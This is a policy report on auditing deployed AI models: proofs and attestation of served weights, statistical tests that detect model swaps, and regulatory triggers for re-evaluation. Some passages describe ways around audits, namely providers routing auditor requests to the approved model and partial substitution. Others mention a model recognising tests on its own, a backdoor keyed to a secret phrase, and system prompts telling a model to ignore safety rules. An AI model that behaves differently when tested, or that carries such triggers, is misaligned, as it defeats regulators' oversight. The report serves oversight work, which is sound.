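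The proofs in Sable and FlashProve also apply to a slightly different model from the one developers normally run. Because rounding makes ordinary calculations unpredictable, both systems convert the model to whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model agreed with the original on the most likely next word 86% of the time. Converted versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. Nobody has reported whether the conversion affects refusals. If Tern's developer wanted to use such proofs, the regulator would have to test the whole-number version, because the proofs apply to that version.

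### How the methods compare

| Method | What it proves | Overhead | Whom or what to trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing and signing | The file is the evaluated one | About 500 seconds per terabyte | Whoever computes the hash and holds the signing key | Usable now; the standard dates from June 2025 |
| Attestation | The machine loaded the approved software and weights | About double on ordinary processors; Schnabl and colleagues expected about five times in all with protected GPUs | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine | In commercial use for privacy, but only a prototype for audits |
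| Running a sample again | The sampled answers fit the approved model | One quick pass for each answer checked | The verifier, who needs the weights, and the records of requests | Open-source tools; used in *INTELLECT-2* |
| Zero-knowledge proof | This answer came from the committed weights | 70 to 95 times the normal computing for FlashProve | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Open-source prototypes |

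For most regulators, attestation combined with some re-running looks like the best choice today. Attestation covers every request with tolerable overhead, and re-running can catch faults in software even when the chip has correctly identified it. Proofs justify their overhead mainly where the verifier trusts neither the developer nor the chip maker, as might happen between rival countries.

### Keeping the weights secret

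Developers of closed models won't hand their weights to every verifier. Publishing a hash doesn't reveal the weights, because nobody can reconstruct a terabyte of numbers from 64 characters. Attested machines also keep the weights secret, and in Schnabl and colleagues' design they hide the test questions from the developer. That would prevent Tern's developer from training the next version on the regulator's 1,000 requests. A user could still try to copy the model by sending it many prompts.

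Re-running is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Karvonen and colleagues' method lets outsiders check open models and developers check their own services, but outsiders can't use it on closed models. One solution would be to re-run the sample on an attested machine with regulator-approved checking software. This could also keep users' conversations private, since the regulator would need to see only the results.

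Some mathematical proofs leak information about the model. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. A service that answered a million requests a day and proved one in 1,000 would reach that number in 20 days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that takes about 12 milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the weights. FlashProve is built to hide the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches.

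### Prompts and filters outside the proof

All these methods can succeed while Tern behaves quite differently from the version the regulator tested. The new system prompt of 15 March instructed Tern to refuse less often, but it left the hash of the weights unchanged. An attestation report would still match if it covered only the weights and the software that runs them. A zero-knowledge proof would also be valid, because the approved weights did produce the answer.

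Filters cause a similar problem. Suppose Tern's weights refuse 960 of the 1,000 dangerous requests and a separate filter catches another 20. If the developer switches off the filter, Tern gives 40 dangerous answers instead of 20, and each can still come with a valid proof that Tern's weights produced it.

The remedy is to have the method check the prompt and the filters too. A signed manifest can list any file, so it could include the system prompt. On an attested machine, the measurements can also cover the filter. Proofs can cover a prompt if the developer commits to it as they do to the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) works towards this for prompts and reasoning that the developer wants to hide from users, although its tests include a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

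Every edit to the prompt would then show up as a mismatch, even adding a harmless greeting. Approving several prompts in advance would help the developer, but not the companies that write their own instructions for Tern. For them, the regulator might require only the developer's part of the prompt to stay the same, but that would allow the locksmith paragraph.

A proof also needs to show that the answer is complete. Solberg points out that FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as valid, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have. If Tern wrote "Take two tablets every four hours. Never take more than eight in a day," a provider using FlashProve could delete the second sentence and still have a valid proof of the first.

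## Testing from outside whether a served model has changed

All the methods for proving which model is running need the developer's help. Without it, a customer can only send Tern prompts, read the answers and, on some services, see the probability the model gave to each word. But the answers come from the whole system, so testing them can reveal a new system prompt or a missing filter.

### An early study of ChatGPT

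Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models the same tasks. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a number was prime 84% of the time in March but only 51% of the time in June. The older GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task. They attribute part of GPT-4's decline to the June version being less likely to work through the problem step by step when asked to.

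The first version of the study used only prime numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that a change in score on such a test could reflect either lost ability or a changed habit. A model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "composite", without working anything out in either case. When they added composite numbers, they found that the models were mostly guessing and GPT-4's usual guess had switched from "prime" to "composite". The 84% and 51% come from a later version of the study that includes both kinds of number.

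The study showed clearly that GPT-4 had changed, but not that it had become worse at mathematics. Evidence of a change is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a service is still running the approved version.

### Comparing two sets of answers

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually gave the name of their family or developer but could rarely state their size or numerical precision. Stating in the system prompt that a model was Meta's Llama usually made it give the wrong name.

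Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves, using what statisticians call a two-sample test:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts. Gao and colleagues mostly used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers to each prompt from a reference model and from the service. The reference can be a copy of the weights that the auditor runs, or the same service at an earlier date.
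3. The auditor measures the distance between the two sets. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they match. The distance is the average match within the first set, plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between the sets.
4. The auditor compares that distance with chance. One way is to shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and see how often the groups are at least as far apart. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

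Suppose an auditor asks the approved version of Tern and the public service to name either blue or green, five times each. The approved version answers "blue" four times and "green" once, and the service answers "green" four times and "blue" once. Within each set, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of answers match, a rate of 0.6. Between the sets, 8 of the 25 pairs match, a rate of 0.32. The distance is therefore 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.56.

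The auditor can't rule out chance, even though the difference looks large. Of the 252 ways to divide these ten answers into two groups of five, 52 (21%) give a distance at least as large. If the auditor had collected ten answers from each source and found eight "blue" answers from one and two from the other, random groups would have been at least that far apart only 2.3% of the time, and the auditor could conclude that the two sources differ.

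Gao and colleagues used a test that, with ten answers per prompt, had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against lower-precision copies and models with a hidden watermark in their text. The test could also detect fine-tuning after one pass through 1,000 training examples. Fine-tuning a model on computer code changed its continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect, which suggests that an auditor doesn't have to guess what a developer was trying to change.

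In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies serving four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is one model as one company serves it. Eleven of the 31 (35%) gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test had a false alarm rate of at most 1% per endpoint, so at most about 0.3 false alarms would be expected across all 31. Each audit cost less than $1.

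Every Perplexity endpoint failed. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together.ai passed every test, even though it had disclosed that it ran models at lower precision. Liang co-founded the company behind Together.ai, but Gao and colleagues say they did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

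### Closed models and resellers

An auditor can't run a private copy of a closed model, but can save its answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses five questions of the kind "pick a number from this list". Models give some answers more often than others, and which answers these are differs from model to model. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each question from the developer's own service. Later, the auditor asks a reseller each question 50 times and uses a chi-squared test, a standard way to compare two sets of counts, to check whether the proportions match.

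In experiments with 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT-6, this method detected nearly every complete substitution. Miao and colleagues estimated that, for four models, an audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and collecting the reference answers cost less than $1. Tern's regulator could ask the same questions on the day of approval and keep the answers.

Changing the system prompt or other settings can also cause the test to detect a difference, even if the weights are the same. This is a false alarm only if the approval covers the weights alone.

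At least some unofficial resellers seem to serve a different model from the one they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers. They tested the identity of the models behind 24 endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed. For one Gemini model, accuracy on medical exam questions was 84% on Google's own service but about 37% on the resellers'. The identity test is probabilistic, so a failure is evidence of a swap but not proof. The three services were also among the more popular ones, not a random sample.

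### Cheaper ways to watch for changes

An annual audit would miss most updates, so audits need to be frequent and therefore inexpensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the auditor averages each one over several requests and compares the averages from two periods.

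*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for services that return only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible first words are almost exactly tied. When the auditor sets the randomness to zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on a border input it switches between two. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model settles on one word.

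To find border inputs, the auditor sends very short random prompts three times each and keeps any that produce different answers. Each later check sends five of these prompts three times each. If a prompt's two possible answers are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same answer all three times in a quarter of checks, so a single prompt would be unreliable. All five prompts would do this in only about one check in 1,000.

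Both studies tested their methods on small open models changed by slight fine-tuning, added noise or the removal of some weights. Each score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures for border inputs come from the later study, which used more models and a wider range of changes.

| Method | What the service must return | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
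|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Token-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

Tracking token probabilities could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned those probabilities. The later study, which used border inputs, found usable prompts for 73 to 78% of 131 endpoints.

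An hourly test with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year. To avoid this, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change in their live monitoring only when the difference was far outside an endpoint's normal variation. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected models with openly available weights.

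This monitoring compared each day's results with the previous day's, so it could miss a slow drift, as a non-inferiority test against the previous version can. A regulator would also need to compare the service's current answers with answers saved at approval.

The border-input study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's own records confirm one of them. On 29 January, the company began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different model with 14 billion.

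### When only some requests go to another model

A company can make substitution harder to detect by doing it for only some requests. Suppose the approved version of Tern outputs "blue" 80% of the time and a cheaper model outputs it 20% of the time. If the service has switched completely, 12 answers from each source give the auditor about an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the service sends only a fifth of requests to the cheaper model, the share of "blue" answers falls from 80% to 68%, and the auditor needs more than 200 answers from each source for the same chance.

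Cai and colleagues found the same weakness in model equality testing. They mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its lower-precision copy. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would raise a false alarm about a service using only the original model.

Partial substitution is easier to detect when the second model is very different from the first. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method that asks the served model for random numbers and strings, and uses a preliminary test to work out how many requests an audit will need. For pairs of models that the preliminary test had shown to be distinguishable enough, the method detected substitution in 30% of requests 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. If the auditor already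 had samples from the second model, the method could also estimate that model's share of the traffic to within about four percentage points.

### Services that recognise the auditor

All these tests assume that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. Volkswagen broke the equivalent assumption in car emissions testing. American regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers, using a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars contained the software.

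Hashing the software would not have exposed Volkswagen's deception if the cars on the road ran the same program as the car in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Their results led regulators to investigate, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

An AI company could do something similar much more easily, since it sees every request before answering. It could look for questions from well-known tests, for accounts that belong to a regulator, or for a customer who asks for a random number 250 times. It could then send those requests to the approved model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. (A model may also recognise a test without any help from the company.)

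*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a related case, which Reuters reported in 2025. When Japanese regulators searched Meta's public ad library for fraudulent ads, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. The regulators' searches then returned fewer fraudulent ads, though Meta had not started checking all its advertisers.

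Companies can also make audits harder without targeting anyone. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had begun to require replies of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked their one-token check there, but the check still worked on OpenAI's own service. They do not report a reason for the change.

One remedy is to make the test look like ordinary use. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take 100 questions from real conversations with ChatGPT and ask the service each one only once. They then get 100 answers to each question from their own copy of the model. A program scores every answer by how unusual its words are for that model, then ranks the service's answer among the other 100. The ranks should be spread evenly if the service is running the same model, so if too many fall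 near one end, it is probably running something else.

This method was good at detecting hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety rules. It was much worse at detecting lower-precision copies, and almost useless for the 8-bit versions of two of the three models. It also needs the weights, so Tern's regulator could use it only if the developer supplied a copy. Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a company that knew the method and rerouted the questions most likely to reveal the change.

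Godinot and colleagues study audits that the company knows about. The audited programs make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the auditor compares approval rates for two groups of people. With 400 cases split equally between the groups, a company can hide one percentage point of the gap in approval rates by changing two answers. Under their protocol, the company has to answer a much larger set of cases. The auditor then uses encryption to retrieve only some of the answers, without revealing which. Because the company doesn't know which cases count, it has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing.

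The auditor catches falsified answers by comparing some of the company's answers with ones collected earlier through the public service. If the auditor can check 20 of the 400 answers this way and the company has changed two, the chance of catching it is about 10%. If the company has had to change 40, the chance rises to about 88%.

Chat models would be harder to check this way, because their answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. The company could also run the approved model for the entire audit. Hiding which questions count wouldn't prevent this, so the auditor would still need answers that the company gave to ordinary customers. A regulator could collect these from volunteers, much as researchers used portable equipment to test Volkswagen's cars on the road.

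### Whether a changed model is less safe

When a test finds a difference, the auditor knows that something has changed, but not what. Zhang and colleagues compared companies that served the same open model and found a difference in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to numerical precision and the low-level programs that do the calculations, not to different models. When Zhu and colleagues used model equality testing, it flagged one company's Mistral service every time. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, and most of the apparent difference disappeared when they put the space back.

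The size of a difference doesn't show whether a model is safe either. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between services with the gap in their scores on a programming test, and the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in that gap. Zhang and colleagues measured how harmful the unofficial resellers' answers were. Some resellers scored nearly twice as high as the official service and others scored lower, so an auditor who knew only that a reseller's answers differed could not have predicted whether they were more or less harmful.

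A model that passes the test may still be unsafe. Someone could train a model to give dangerous help only after a secret phrase, and its answers about favourite colours might stay much the same. Even Tern's lower-precision copy might pass a small test because ten answers per prompt were too few to show the difference.

These tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a safety evaluation. If a check that costs a few dollars a year or less detects a change in Tern, the regulator can send the 1,000 dangerous requests again and count the refusals. Chauvin and colleagues observed about 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a regulator that watched 100 endpoints would have 86 suspected changes to investigate each year. Companies might offer little help. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four of them about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply,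 and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. Unlike a customer, a regulator could require an explanation as a condition of approval.

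## Which updates to a general-purpose model should need a new evaluation

Once a regulator knows that Tern has changed, it has to decide whether the old evaluation is still good enough. Repeating the whole evaluation after every change would be slow. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks, but OpenAI once made five changes to GPT-5.2 in little more than a month.

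A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a developer must evaluate a model again. Triggers can depend on:

- **Elapsed time:** six months have passed since the last evaluation.
- **Added training compute:** the developer has used more than a set amount of computing on further training.
- **Measured capability:** the new version scores higher on a test of, for example, hacking.
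- **Change of use:** someone uses the model for a new purpose, such as choosing whom to hire.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems used in eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education and policing, as well as safety components of certain products. Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

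Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that under the EU's general guide to product rules, the provider need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

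The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* is slightly stricter than the definition because it covers any change that "may affect" compliance. This matters for AI because almost any retraining may affect accuracy.

For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*) exempts from a new assessment any changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, but the FDA reviews each plan before authorising it. For hiring tools and most other systems in the sensitive areas, the provider carries out the EU assessment itself, so no outsider has to approve the plan. A provider can also reduce its later assessment work by describing the planned changes broadly.

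CERRE tests the definition on a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. If the company starts using it to decide promotions and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The company retrains the tool on the latest 12 months of applications, and its performance shifts slightly between demographic groups.
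- Staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the tool's settings, without changing any code or training data.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly changes its accuracy.

The answer depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated.

CERRE also describes a hospital where one AI system rates the risk of each patient's operation and another uses that rating to set the patient's alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on newer patients, as planned, and its accuracy improves. The retraining is probably not a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" rating now describes a different group of patients, so the ward alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. A trigger applied to one product at a time would miss this.

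CERRE recommends that regulators publish lists of changes that do and don't need a new evaluation, as the EU already does for medical software. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

These high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for safety components and other regulated products. It left the definition and the exemption unchanged.

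A system on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company's hiring tool released on 1 December 2027 could stay outside the rules for as long as its design does not change significantly. This gives the vendor a reason to put off updates, including ones that would make the tool fairer.

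### EU rules for general-purpose models

Most of this does not apply to Tern, because a general-purpose chat system has no conformity assessment to compare a new version with. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the strictest of which cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

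European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, whatever the provider does to it in between. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions, notes that under the draft a provider's own modifications could have created a new model. Under the final version, Tern's lower-precision copy and retrained checkpoint are both still the model that the developer first released. (The insurance company's fine-tune is different, because the Commission applies a separate compute test to companies that modify someone else's model.)

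A provider of a model with systemic risk must assess the risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. It also cannot restart the count of training compute with each version. If Tern's original training took 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and two rounds of retraining each added 10<sup>24</sup>, the total would be 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the developer would have to notify the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

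The details are in a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk. Developers who sign the code run quick, often automated tests at set trigger points. They choose and justify these points themselves, based on factors such as time, training compute or the number of people with access.

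Under the code, developers must repeat the full risk assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses, serious incidents and better test methods. If developers change the model deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. They can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

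Each developer also has to state in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its case for safety. Tern's developer might write that its case depends on Tern being unable to run laboratory equipment. If the developer later connected Tern to a laboratory robot, Tern would need a new assessment, even though its weights had not changed.

Even when no other trigger applies, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have stayed the same or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

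### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A developer can also skip the six-monthly report, and independent outside testing, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For each risk, it must meet three conditions:

1. It foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
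3. It knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

This works like a non-inferiority test in which a high score counts against the new model. It seems to guard against a gradual decline over many versions, because the reference model must itself have completed the full assessment. But models that were on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as references without that assessment, provided the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks unacceptable.

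The capability tests suit a smaller or cheaper model, such as Tern's lower-precision copy, better than an ordinary update, because developers usually want an update to score higher. The tests would also fail to detect a version that was no more capable than the reference but refused less often. Under the third condition, the developer would have to notice the drop in refusals itself.

### American rules on updated models

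California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new "frontier model" or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

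The law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to explain in its published safety framework how it decides, and review the framework at least once a year. This gives the developer a lot of freedom, but it must follow what it has written, and the state's Attorney General can seek penalties if it doesn't. The Attorney General can therefore enforce precise criteria but has little to enforce if they are vague. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on substantially modified models, but they don't have to explain how they identify them.

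New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It has the same compute threshold, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that developers, as in California, decide when a modification is substantial enough to report.

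Developers don't need either state's approval before releasing an update, and an update can have serious effects without creating a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o would probably not have needed a risk summary on those grounds.

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that the result amounts to one. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders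 therefore can't tell which updates, if any, would start a new 30-day period.

### Triggers in developers' own frameworks

The first safety frameworks from the large AI companies relied heavily on "effective compute", the amount of training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, to decide when to retest a model. OpenAI's draft *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 called for them after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

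In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its multiple with a list of cases that call for a new evaluation. The list included every new frontier model and significant changes to how an existing model was deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Smaller updates counted only if they brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. Companies revise these documents often, so the figures show how such triggers work but are not a guide to today's rules.

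If the threshold is a multiple of compute, the developer knows before training begins whether an update will reach it. But many small updates can together stay below it, since seven in a row that each added 10% would fall just short of a doubling. The problem with OpenAI's rule for smaller updates is that the developer can't know whether a gain is unexpectedly large until it has tested for it.

### What each trigger misses

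Each kind of trigger misses some changes that matter and catches others that don't:

| Trigger | A change it misses | A harmless case it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Six months since the last evaluation | The flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days | A model that hasn't changed at all |
| A set amount of added compute | Tern's new system prompt, which needed no training | Long training on Icelandic novels that leaves dangerous abilities as they were |
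| A higher score on capability tests | The same system prompt, because Tern knows no more but refuses less | Better translation from Welsh |
| A new purpose | Tern's retrained checkpoint, which has the same uses as before | Staff who start using a chat assistant to summarise job applications but still judge the applicants themselves |

Measuring updates by compute also misses some retraining that changes a model's capabilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that some institutions quickly changed open models' capabilities by fine-tuning them on fairly small amounts of data. The post gives no test results, but the claim is plausible, and the Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability.

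Fixed thresholds go out of date too. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In 2025 they warned that, by some estimates, hundreds of models would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within a few years. A regulator that wanted to watch only the most dangerous models would then have to raise the threshold or choose another measure.

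Measured behaviour comes closest to what a regulator wants to know, provided the tests cover both what a model can do and what it tends to do. For Tern, the regulator could require a short test after every change to the weights, system prompt, filters or tools, and a full evaluation if the results changed by more than a set amount. The friendlier system prompt of 15 March would then trigger a full evaluation, but a harmless greeting would not.

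The other triggers are still useful. An annual evaluation could find faults that the short test didn't measure. A new purpose should trigger an evaluation directly, because the old test may contain no questions about it. The regulator can use compute to learn that a large update is coming in time to prepare.

### A change plan for Tern's retrained checkpoint

Suppose that on 1 March the regulator had authorised both Tern and a plan modelled on the FDA's. The plan covers only the kind of retraining the developer did on 20 June. All the numbers are illustrative.

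The developer may train Tern's approved checkpoint further on recent text and conversations of the kinds the developer used before, with up to 5% of the original training compute. The developer may not change the model's architecture or add tools or kinds of input. The system prompt and filters must stay the same, so that any difference in the results comes from the retraining.

**Tests.** An outside laboratory runs them and keeps the questions secret.

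| What the laboratory measures | Test | Result needed for release |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of dangerous requests | 5,000 new requests | The whole 95% confidence interval is above 97% |
| Refusal by topic | The same requests, with 1,000 on each of five topics | No topic is more than 2 points below the best approved version |
| Needless refusal | 2,000 harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as doses of medicine | Tern refuses no more than 3% |
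| Flattery | 1,000 conversations in which the user is wrong | Tern agrees no more than 2 points more often than the original did |
| Dangerous knowledge | Questions about weapons and hacking, put to a copy trained not to refuse | The score is no more than 2 points above the original's |

The laboratory also runs the original version on every test, in case the new questions are easier or harder than the old ones.

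To pass the first test, Tern must refuse at least 4,872 of the 5,000 requests. The original test of 1,000 requests would be too small. Tern would have to refuse at least 979 of them, and a version exactly as good as the original, with a true refusal rate of 98%, would fail more than a third of the time. With 5,000 requests, such a version would fail well under 1% of the time.

If the checkpoint passes every test, the developer sends the regulator the results and a hash of the new weights five business days before release. The developer then offers the checkpoint to 1% of users for a week and keeps the previous version ready to restore. A checkpoint that fails any test needs a full evaluation before release.

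The plan ends after 12 months or four attempts, including failed ones. The limit on attempts matters because the first test has about a 3.5% chance of passing a version whose true refusal rate is exactly 97%. Over four independent attempts, the chance of at least one such pass is about 13%.

The FDA would also expect an impact assessment. For Tern, the assessment should consider whether training that reduces needless refusals could also make the model comply with dangerous requests.

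### Where the plan breaks down

The limits on training data are less precise than they look. If the maker of an intensive care monitor retrains it on new heart readings, the new data is much like the old. But a few months of new text could include a method for getting round Tern's refusals, or a paper on making a virus spread faster. The developer could train Tern on that text and still follow the plan, because it had used text of that kind before.

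Limiting how much dangerous knowledge a model may gain from an update conflicts with the reason for retraining it. Retraining a monitor to give fewer false alarms doesn't make it better at anything harmful, but a chat model that improves at chemistry may help both students and poisoners. Under a strict limit, many of the updates that the developer most wanted to release would therefore need a full evaluation. That may be the right result, but the plan would then save work mainly on modest updates.

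Another difficulty is that an FDA plan must keep the device's intended use the same, while Tern's users find new uses without telling anyone. CERRE points out that a general-purpose system with tools and access to a company's files might contribute to a high-risk activity, such as hiring, even if nobody deployed it for that purpose. This would not count as a change of use under the plan, because the developer never defined the use narrowly.

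The tests also reflect past failures. Flattery is on the list because of what happened with GPT-4o, and the next serious fault may be one that nobody has thought to measure. The laboratory would test only Tern, but other companies may have built products that depend on the old version's answers, just as the ward alarm depended on the old risk ratings.

A plan would work better for a single product built on Tern, such as an assistant that only answers questions about insurance claims. The plan's tests could cover most of what customers ask, and the regulator could treat a request to add medical advice as a new use. For Tern as a whole, the regulator could authorise the plan only on the understanding that passing the tests shows an update is no worse, within the stated margins, on the five things the laboratory measured.

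## Fine-tuned versions and who answers for them

On 5 May an insurance company trained Tern further on 20,000 of its own customer conversations. If the regulator's approval of 1 March also covered this fine-tune, the company could put it into service without testing how it handles dangerous requests. The argument for letting a fine-tune inherit approval is reasonable as far as the model's knowledge is concerned, because the fine-tune keeps nearly everything the original model learned and conversations about burst pipes don't teach it how to build a bomb. But the argument gives little reason to expect that the fine-tune will still refuse dangerous requests.

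### Two ways to fine-tune a model

Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on its own computers, and the customer uses the new version without receiving the weights. The developer can screen the examples, add some of its own, test the result and refuse to run it.

If the developer has published the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, anyone can download them and fine-tune them privately. The developer may never learn that the fine-tuned version exists, and can influence it only before publishing the original weights.

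With a fine-tuning service, it isn't obvious who has modified the model. The European Commission (2025) decides this case by case in its guidelines on general-purpose models, and control of the weights may be an important factor. On that basis, Tern's developer might count as the modifier, even though the insurance company chose the data.

### Safety after harmless training

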